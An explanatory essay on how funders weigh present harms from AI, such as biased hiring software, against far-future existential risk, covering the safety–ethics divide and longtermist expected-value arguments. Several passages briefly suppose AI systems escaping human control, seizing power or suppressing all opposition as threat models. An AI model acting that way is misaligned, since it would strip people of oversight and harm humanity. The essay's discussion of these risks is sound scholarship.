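# Weighing present harms from AI against its far-future stakes

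## Present harms, far-future stakes and the communities that study them

A foundation, regulator or researcher who wants to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does has limited money and time. A grant might pay for audits of hiring software, which sorts and ranks job applicants and may mark some down for their sex or race. The same grant might instead pay for research on how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Whoever spends the grant chooses between the two, even without thinking of it as a choice. The audits address a present harm, meaning damage that AI systems do now or will do within a few years. Other present harms include fraud, job loss and the use of AI in war. The control research addresses a far-future concern, meaning one about effects that would last for centuries or longer.

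The argument for the control research usually rests on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as under a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the main priority in today's most important decisions. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, derives longtermism from a principle of equality. If all lives count the same, then future lives arguably do too, and there could be many more of them. The political stereotype of longtermism as indifferent to equality therefore oversimplifies the view. Baum notes the irony that some longtermists pass over racial bias because of the same principle that leads people to oppose it.

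AI is relevant here because it might change the course of history. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Estimates of when it will arrive are called timelines, and "short timelines" means within a few years. The writer and funder Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century for humanity's whole future, chiefly because of advanced AI.

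Prioritisation means ranking problems or actions by how much good an extra unit of money or work would do. A much worse problem may still be a poor use of the next million dollars, because plenty of well-funded people already work on it or because nobody knows what to do about it. When results are uncertain, people usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant that is certain to spare 100 people an unfair rejection has the same expected value as a grant with a 1% chance of sparing 10,000. Those grants are easy to compare because both prevent the same kind of harm. Comparing hiring audits with control research is harder, because someone must decide how many unfair rejections weigh as much as one death and how much a person not yet born counts, and then estimate the probability of an event without precedent.

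### How two camps formed

The worry about controlling AI is nearly as old as the field. Baum traces it to the AI researcher I.J. Good, who warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems built for one task, and many came to regard talk of anything more ambitious as bad for their reputation. Two developments revived the subject in the 2010s. A technique called deep learning made AI useful in medicine and cars, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about machines that might escape human control, which several celebrities took up.

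A backlash followed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that such hand-wringing was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum called the two sides futurists and presentists.

Crawford made the case at more length with Ryan Calo in *Nature* that October. Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed out that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI systems, with no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on the people concerned. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software used by American judges wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Another example was a system for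 predicting complications from pneumonia. It recommended sending asthma patients home, despite their high risk, because they rarely appeared in the records it learned from. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying such systems in their social setting, so the dispute was partly about funding from early on.

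According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both took formal shape from the mid-2010s. AI safety formed around alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, while AI ethics formed around statements of principle and two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Much safety research left universities or never entered them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field based largely in AI companies and non-profits, with money from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. One such donor, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI.

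Some researchers objected to the split all along. Baum (2016) argued that some actions serve both concerns, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake. The picture of two camps persisted anyway. The journalist Kelsey Piper described them for general readers in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022), and the Genetic Literacy Project (2022) reprinted her remark that they "sometimes stridently dislike each other". In 2023, an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the angry replies to it, established this picture in the press. By that September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three camps.

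Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the stereotypes of the AI ethics and AI safety communities in order to challenge them. In the stereotype, ethics people see social injustice at the root of AI's harms and dismiss the excitement about AI as hype, while safety people see a technical problem and believe the excitement. Bristow and colleagues still find four real differences. The two sides disagree about how likely we are to get AI that nobody can control. They also differ morally, in that safety research mostly expresses utilitarian values, the interests of the greatest number, while ethics research gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. The two sides come from different academic cultures, and ethics people have more faith than safety people in developers' power to put things right.

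Survey evidence supports the difference over probability, though the groups don't divide quite as the stereotype suggests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Participants also rated their agreement with the statement that such risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. On this point, safety researchers differ from other technical people as well as from ethicists.

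### How far the two fields work together

Counts of published papers give a less dramatic picture than press coverage does. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the co-authorship ties they measured, 83.1% joined authors from the same field. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network.

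So there is a moderate gap between the fields. Roytburg and Miller also call the links across it fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network and has little to do with the split between safety and ethics. In addition, 51% of the authors with two or more papers are "mixed", meaning their work matched keywords from both lists. Combining the separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) gives exactly the headline 83.1% if every tie leaving one group goes to the other, so it looks as if Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed authors out of that figure or sorted them onto one side. Keywords are a loose test of what someone works on, but a field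 in which half the regular authors use both vocabularies is hard to describe as two camps.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT and half from safety researchers and laboratories. They used a language model to score how directly each paper engages with the other field and how far it joins the two sets of concerns, and they checked a sample by hand. In their results, 95.4% of the papers do not engage with the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention it.

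Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tension, but their scores can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. Someone writing about how to measure fairness in credit scoring has no particular reason to mention runaway AI. The fields mostly ignore each other, and the few papers that do engage may be more informative. Only 32 papers, under 1%, are attempts to discredit the other side, and 59 are attempts to build common ground. Hostile papers are rare in both fields, making up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

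AI safety research has grown relative to AI ethics research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics by 1,282 papers to 1,213. Silva and Oduro, who are critics of AI safety, stress that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. But only 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most of the work is on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), attacking models to find their weak points, and training them to behave. Much of that could serve present users as readily as future generations. The count leaves out preprints and company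 reports, where a good deal of work on catastrophic risk appears, so it understates how much of that work exists.

The result also depends on what "safety" covers. Silva and Oduro took a narrow definition from AI companies' safety frameworks, and they note that most of these frameworks contain no threshold for discrimination in areas such as employment. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple account that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, which would include the audit of hiring software. They find this account appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

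### Four dimensions in "near-term" and "long-term"

The names "near-term" and "long-term" cause more trouble than the names of the fields. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions in circulation and found that people were using the pair to mark four differences at once:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is about today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
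- **Impacts:** whether it is about immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the effects are well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether to look at effects of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose their subject, and the tension between problems that are certain and problems that are extreme may be what divides the communities.

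Writers switched between these meanings, sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as the ones society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as the ones that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. This kind of switching led writers to rebut claims their opponents had not made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as a disagreement over how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk now.

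The hiring software from the start of this section, and two larger worries, fall in quite different places on the four dimensions.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's systems | Immediate; may persist if lost jobs hold back a career or a community | High: auditors can measure it | Serious for each person, spread over many; no threat to humanity as a whole |
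| AI-aided concentration of power | Anything from today's surveillance tools to much more advanced AI | Could begin within years and last for generations | Middling: the tools exist, the outcome is a guess | Very large; existential if it became permanent |
| Loss of control within five years | More advanced than today's | Begins soon, may never end | Low, and experts disagree sharply | The largest possible |

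Only the hiring software is near-term in nearly every respect, and even there Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current systems could have lasting, irreversible consequences for inequality. They worry that research neglects this combination of present technology and distant effects. Concentration of power is hard to classify as either near-term or long-term. A government could use AI to watch its opponents this year, and its successors could still be in office a century later as a result.

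Loss of control within five years exposes a weakness in the scheme, because "impacts" covers both when an effect begins and how long it lasts, and this effect would begin soon and might never end. If timelines are short, some "long-term" concerns are therefore soon enough to count as near-term. Baum reports Etzioni's suggestion that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention, but that objection doesn't apply to someone who expects the danger within five. Such a person doesn't have to be a longtermist to worry, since almost everyone the event would kill is already alive. Bristow and colleagues object to both labels on similar grounds, arguing that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and that failures of control may do serious harm within the decade.

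Expecting the danger sooner changes how people work, though it doesn't make the danger more certain, because a short timeline is a disputed forecast. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, told Transformer that someone who expects AI of human-like breadth to take off in the next two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Such people skip the journals and conferences where they might have met researchers from the other field.

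### Three questions that the debate runs together

Even with better labels, the funder would still have to decide what to fund. Arguments about that decision tend to merge three questions: whether present harms and far-future stakes can be compared on any single scale, whether one decision-maker should weigh them on it, and whether they in fact draw on the same money, people and attention.

Two well-known remarks show how claims about the size of a danger get merged with claims about competition between dangers. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, whom an interviewer asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once we are all extinct, the other issues cease to matter. His claim is about size, and it leaves open whether work on surveillance takes anything away from preventing extinction. Crawford's word "distraction" is a claim about competition,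 which could be true or false however grave the danger of extinction is.

Whether a common scale exists is a question for moral philosophy, and partly for forecasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate normative disagreements, such as whether people alive today have a special claim on us or whether the worst off should come first, from empirical ones, such as how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it. Some moral commitments fit on a scale easily. A person who cares most about the worst off can count a gain to them double, or tenfold. Others are harder to fit, since someone who thinks that a rejected applicant has a claim of justice against the employer may deny that any number of future lives cancels it. Ng's scepticism was empirical. He doubted that anyone could yet work productively on the dangers of advanced AI, and if he was right, an extra dollar spent on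 them achieves little however large the stakes.

Even if a scale does exist, it doesn't follow that everyone should use it. An employment regulator has a legal duty to act on discrimination and no authority to trade that duty for research on AI control. A sociologist who has spent ten years on labour markets would probably be mediocre at studying neural networks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see value in keeping the communities partly apart, since forcing them together could dilute both lines of inquiry. A foundation free to spend on anything, or a government setting its research budget, has more reason to use the scale, because otherwise habit or lobbying will decide how the money is divided.

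Whether work on present harms and work on far-future stakes compete is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the resource. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide itself as a struggle over scarce attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. According to Bristow and colleagues, the two sides disagree about, among other things, how far resources are zero-sum. Baum argued that for people with a long-term outlook, transformative AI competes with nuclear war and global warming, because near-term AI was never one of their priorities. If so, a longtermist donor's money would not have gone to audits of AI hiring tools anyway.

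Silva and Oduro's counts are some evidence against the idea that safety grew by taking researchers from ethics. While safety's share of papers rose about thirteenfold, the share for ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, though, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, and the counts cannot show how much ethics research there would have been without the boom in safety. These conferences also accepted more papers every year. A legislature has a limited number of sitting days, so competition for its time could be much stronger.

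## The longtermist calculation that counts every future person

The simplest way to compare hiring audits with control research would be to count lives, giving a life in the year 30,000 the same weight as one today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) contains the classic calculation of this kind. On Bostrom's approach, the value of reducing a risk is the drop in its probability multiplied by the value of the future that the catastrophe would destroy. If extinction would prevent a trillion lives, then a project that lowers its probability by one in a million is worth a million lives.

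Bostrom estimated how many future lives humanity loses by waiting to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion lives. If conscious minds could run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second. Despite these losses, Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million is 1% of a billion. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one in 100 million. Bostrom added that someone who counts only existing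 people has to balance speed against safety, because those people grow old and die during the wait.

### What $100 buys, according to Greaves and MacAskill

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply this reasoning to how a society or a person should spend money that could go to any cause, and to which career a person should choose. They claim that in these decisions, which they consider the most important today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. An employment regulator with a fixed legal duty faces neither decision. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also describe the standard case for longtermism as covering a small set of risks and choices.

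Greaves and MacAskill use bednets that protect people from malaria as their benchmark for the most good money can do in the near term. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate that 10¹⁴ people, or 100 trillion, have yet to live if humanity stays on Earth, lasts about as long as a typical mammal species (a million years) and numbers ten billion per century. Settling the solar system raises the figure to 10²⁷, and digital minds spread across the Milky Way raise it to 10⁴⁵.

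An expected value averages over all these possibilities, and the largest ones dominate the average. A 50% chance that humanity dies out soon only halves the expected number of future people, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴. For 10¹⁴, they assume no digital minds and no settlement of space.

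Their figures for AI safety assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, well below the 5% median in the surveys they cite. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would cut the risk by one in 100,000, and that each $100 would cut it by one in a trillion.

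| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ are at stake | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, only AI safety beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety, and the 1% is their own judgement. When they wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on the subject, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was spending under $30 million a year on it, and they call this neglect crucial to their argument. Funding has grown since, so the next $100 probably achieves less, though it would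 have to achieve thousands of times less for bednets to match it.

Greaves and MacAskill can also defend work on AI without claiming that it is good to create more people. Extinction counts as a loss of 100 trillion lives only if it is bad when happy people never come to exist, and many philosophers reject that view. But an AI system that seized power might build a vast civilisation of its own, and a dictator with advanced AI might rule billions of people indefinitely. In both cases a large population exists anyway, and what is at stake is how well its members live.

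The calculation depends on a zero rate of pure time preference, which means giving well-being the same weight whenever it occurs. If each year counted 1% less than the one before, the entire future of a steady population would be worth only about 100 years of it, and the 100 trillion lives would count as about 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat the argument. They report that nearly all moral philosophers favour zero, but in one survey only 38% of economists who specialise in the question agreed.

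### The break-even point for $1 million

A foundation with $1 million can use the calculation to find how far research must lower the risk of extinction to save as many lives as a health charity would. If the charity saves a life for every $5,000, the million saves 200 lives. If preventing extinction would save N lives, research that lowers its probability by p saves p × N lives in expectation, so the two grants are equal when p = 200/N. If N is 8 billion, roughly the number of people now alive, the research must lower the probability by 2.5 in 100 million. If N is 100 trillion because future people are counted, the required reduction is 2 in a trillion, which is 12,500 times smaller.

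Estimates of how much $1 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe differ widely. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) uses a deliberately pessimistic figure. The money would hire ten people for a year, which is two trillionths of humanity's working hours over the next thousand years, and from that share he derives a cut in risk of 2 in 100 trillion. For comparison, he cites a guess by Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or 1 in 10 million per $1 million. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. The comparison below sets them beside Greaves and MacAskill's and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone.

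| What $1 million buys | Cut in risk | Lives saved if N is 8 billion | Lives saved if N is 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk research, Tarsney's low figure | 2 in 100 trillion | 0.00016 | 2 |
| Pandemic preparation, Greaves and MacAskill | 1.8 in a trillion | 0.015 | 180 |
| AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million |
| Reducing extinction risk, Todd | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 10 million |
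| Health charity | – | 200 | 200 |

The choice of N changes the winner only for AI safety. With either value of N, the health charity wins on Tarsney's figure and risk reduction wins on Todd's. The estimates of p differ by a factor of five million, while the two values of N differ by a factor of 12,500. So counting 100 trillion people does not by itself determine a funder's choice, and a funder who counts only the living could still choose AI safety. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, as in the surveys, instead of 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's method gives 4,000 living people saved. With N at 10²⁴, risk reduction easily beats the charity even on Tarsney's figure.

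The example treats all deaths as equal, whether the person is two or ninety. It leaves out all benefits except survival, and any harm that either grant might do. It also assumes that if humanity survives AI, it will survive later dangers too, since otherwise N is much smaller. Whether risk will fall after a "time of perils" is disputed.

For a funder choosing between control research and hiring audits, the calculation's largest omission is the audits, which save few lives, if any. If 10,000 unfair rejections weighed as much as one death, a $1 million audit would have to prevent two million of them to match the health charity, even before counting future people. A donor who rejects longtermism but keeps the rest of the method would therefore probably buy bednets. Counting deaths per dollar already puts work on most present harms from AI at a disadvantage, and including future people increases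 that disadvantage.

### How good the surviving future would be

A count of lives also treats every future in which humanity survives as equally good. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, drops that assumption. He multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless, which he calls Surviving, by the value of the future if we do avoid it, which he calls Flourishing. He measures value as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

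His example puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, figures close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible one would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

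The factor of 36 compares two complete solutions that nobody can achieve. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also compares equal small steps, and finds a smaller advantage: one extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. The factor for complete solutions also varies widely with the inputs. At 65% survival and 50% of achievable value it is only 1.9, and at 99% and 1% it is 9,801. The two gains are equal whenever the two percentages are equal, so the case for improving good futures depends on quality being further below its maximum than survival is. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* accepts that if survival were very likely to lead to a near-best future, ensuring survival would offer more.

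Nobody can measure the 10%. Forethought defines full value as the value of a future better than 99.99% of the futures a person thinks possible, weighted by probability. A future could be wonderful by present standards and still score 10% on that scale. The model also assumes that the future is worth having on average. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that our descendants may differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral in value. Moorhouse, who wrote part of the series with MacAskill, replied that they had left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures were very unlikely.

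Forethought also argues that a world that needs rescuing from catastrophe is more likely to be badly run, with a less valuable future. In a simple example, we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. The average risk is 20%, and average Flourishing is 10%. If we then learn that our efforts have just averted a catastrophe, we are 95% likely to be in the badly run world, and the future we saved is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best. Preventing catastrophes is then worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.

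Money may still achieve more when spent on survival. A single company can pay for research on controlling AI, while rules for outer space or for the treatment of digital minds need many governments to agree. Research on space and digital minds might also come too late, and is more promising if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, is at least three years away. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is doubt about what such work can achieve, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have comparable priority.

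Some of the work MacAskill recommends on Flourishing also concerns the present, above all preventing a few people from using AI to concentrate power. But he thinks special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival, since a catastrophe would kill those people.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly fail, and then the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires gambles like this however small the probability, as long as the payoff is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill, who give the example, regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

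Defenders of the calculation reply by citing a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which describes a long series of gambles. The first offers a good prize for certain. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of winning and a much larger prize, until the last offers a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who accepts every step ends up preferring the last gamble to the first. To avoid that, a person must refuse some step, for instance by declining to swap a 50% chance of saving a thousand people for a 49.9% chance of saving any number, however large. That also seems absurd, and Beckstead and Thomas show that it leads to other strange results. But their argument shows only that both positions have unwelcome consequences, and someone may reasonably find the refusal easier to accept than the gamble.

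Greaves and MacAskill also question whether the probabilities are small enough to be a problem. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles or a seat belt to drive 500, when the risk of death is one in a million. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, a government that spends it is acting on a higher probability than the cyclist is. A person who gives $10,000 of that billion lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that people take few everyday precautions against probabilities that small. The foundation's $1 million lowers the risk by one in 100 million.

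Small probabilities can also enter through N, when a calculation gives a little weight to an enormous future. In Thornley's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper, Tarsney multiplies a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will spread through space, a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will then be very secure, and a one-in-a-million chance that it will fill the regions around stars with minds. Risk reduction then beats public health by a factor of more than a hundred billion, and that result depends entirely on a joint probability of one in a trillion. A donor who distrusts such reasoning can assume only 100 trillion future people, all on Earth, and still prefer AI safety on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. On Tarsney's own low figure, the case for AI safety depends on the enormous futures. Tarsney thinks that choices like this are borderline, even under a theory that lets people ignore some small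 probabilities.

### Not knowing what will help

A donor also needs some reason to expect a grant to do more good than harm. Even a trip to the shops changes who meets whom, and so which people are born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when we compare one trip with another. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that the research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

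The philosopher David Thorstad is less confident. In a summary from the Global Priorities Institute, he argues that if we can hardly forecast whether an act's huge effect on the future will be wonderful or terrible, the good and bad possibilities cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill's own account of AI suggests how this might happen. They fear both AI systems that escape human control and a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to rule forever. Research that makes AI do what its owner intends reduces the first danger but may increase the second. It could still be worth funding, but whether it does more good than harm is less obvious than it is for an asteroid survey.

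Past forecasts give little help in judging how well people can predict the far future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead, although Tarsney points out that it stayed significantly better than chance. Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be used to check accuracy. How far people can predict and control the far future is still one of the main questions in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics.

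Without such a record, the probabilities are partly a matter of taste. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this complaint, and they calculate how pessimistic someone must be to reject their conclusion. If there are 100 trillion future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They call these numbers unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. Yet the numbers imply a cut in risk five times larger than the one Tarsney assumed for the same money. Tarsney deliberately chose a figure unfavourable to longtermism and was modelling pandemic research, but he evidently did not think the figure was too low to use.

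Some philosophers respond that people should hold a range of probabilities here rather than one exact figure. If control research does more expected good than bednets at one end of the range and less at the other, neither grant ranks above the other. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range is that wide, though they are more confident in rejecting the single pessimistic estimate.

History is a further reason for modesty. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, with no idea what science would one day do. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it is rational to act on what one knows, as long as the estimate leaves room for possibilities nobody has thought of. They add that a society too ignorant to act directly could pay for research into what would help, or save its money in a fund until good opportunities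 appear. But a fund held for decades is of little use to someone who expects transformative AI within five years.

### Effects that fade

Most of what people do leaves no trace after a few centuries, and Thorstad finds few established cases of lasting effects. If the benefits of control research faded in the same way, multiplying them by 100 trillion would be a mistake. Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of some decisions fade, but deny that this is true when a society decides how to spend its money. They point to "persistent states", which the world tends to stay in once it has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, and rule by an AI system that can copy itself and suppress all opposition might be another. An action that changes which of these states the world settles into could matter for as long as the state lasts.

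Tarsney built two models to test how long such a difference must last. He compares $1 million of public health work, which yields 10,000 years of healthy life, with $1 million of research to prevent a catastrophe. The research stops mattering once a later event leaves the world in the same state with or without it. For example, a war might destroy the civilisation that the research saved, or a new civilisation might arise if humanity had died out. Tarsney assumes that the yearly probability of such events is constant from a thousand years in the future onward.

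If humanity spreads to other stars, the research is the better choice as long as that probability is below about 0.0135% a year, an average wait of some 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, the limit is about 1.2 in 100 million a year, an average wait of 83 million years, and Thornley thinks an Earthbound civilisation would probably face more danger than that. The second limit rises to about 0.6% a year under milder assumptions, in which the research cuts risk by one in ten billion and the future civilisation holds 100 times as much value as the present one. That cut in risk is still only a hundredth of what Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 million of AI safety work. Fading is therefore a serious problem for a donor who thinks the money achieves almost nothing, but a much smaller one for a donor who accepts their estimate.

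In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the past may be a poor guide to how quickly effects fade. Effects have faded because rulers die, children reject their parents' values, and no founder can force later generations to obey a constitution. AGI could remove all these limits. A dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a set of laws, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. It could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill is not confident that anything like this will happen. Still, he expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, mostly in ways other than extinction or an AI takeover.

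He also thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction could then be worth about 75% less than the usual calculation implies, which is a modest correction compared with estimates that differ by a factor of millions.

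Injustices of the kind that Prunkl and Whittlestone worried about could matter in the longtermist calculation if the norms of one period could become permanent. MacAskill suggests that once people can design their descendants' preferences, they may entrench whatever moral views prevail at the time. A society used to unfair automated decisions might keep them. An audit of one firm's hiring software would do little to prevent this unless it also changed the law or people's expectations, so the calculation favours audits that set precedents over those that correct a single employer.

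### Duties that a sum cannot cancel

Someone can accept every number above and still reject the conclusion. An employer whose software marks down women has wronged the women it turns away, and no benefit to other people, however many, makes that acceptable. Giving extra weight to the worst off, which Greaves and MacAskill say would change their conclusion only slightly, does not answer this objection. Large enough benefits to others could still outweigh the harm to these women, but the women would still have a claim against the employer who wronged them.

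Greaves and MacAskill reply with an argument meant for people who do not judge actions by results alone. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies. They allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes, and they deny that a better distant future could justify atrocities like those of the French Revolution. But donating to AI safety instead of bednets does not involve torturing anyone or breaking a promise.

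This reply works for a foundation that had no part in the discrimination and is deciding where to give. It does not work for the employer, who must repair the software or stop using it, and cannot make up for the discrimination by funding control research. The same holds for an AI company whose own product does the damage. A government is a harder case, because it owes its citizens equal treatment and also has to protect them from disasters. The objection from justice therefore limits what the calculation can excuse, but leaves decision-makers considerable freedom in spending money they don't owe to anyone.

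Some philosophers object to the adding up itself, because they hold that a tiny benefit to each of many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one. A grant that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million improves each person's prospects by only that much, while a lawyer who frees a wrongly jailed defendant gives one person back years of life. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier made almost no difference to any particular person, yet fighting could still be a duty. They concede in a footnote that nothing in their examples requires giving up a chance to save many identified people, and a donor who turns down the lawyer does give up a similar chance. The concession matters less for audits and bednets, which mostly help people nobody can name in advance.

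The high-stakes reply also requires a larger future population than the break-even example. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the stakes are high enough "at least on our main and low estimates", which are 10²⁴ and 10¹⁸ people, but they do not claim this for 100 trillion. A donor who expects humanity to stay on Earth and believes victims of present injustice have a special claim to help can therefore accept their figures for AI safety and still deny any duty to put it first.

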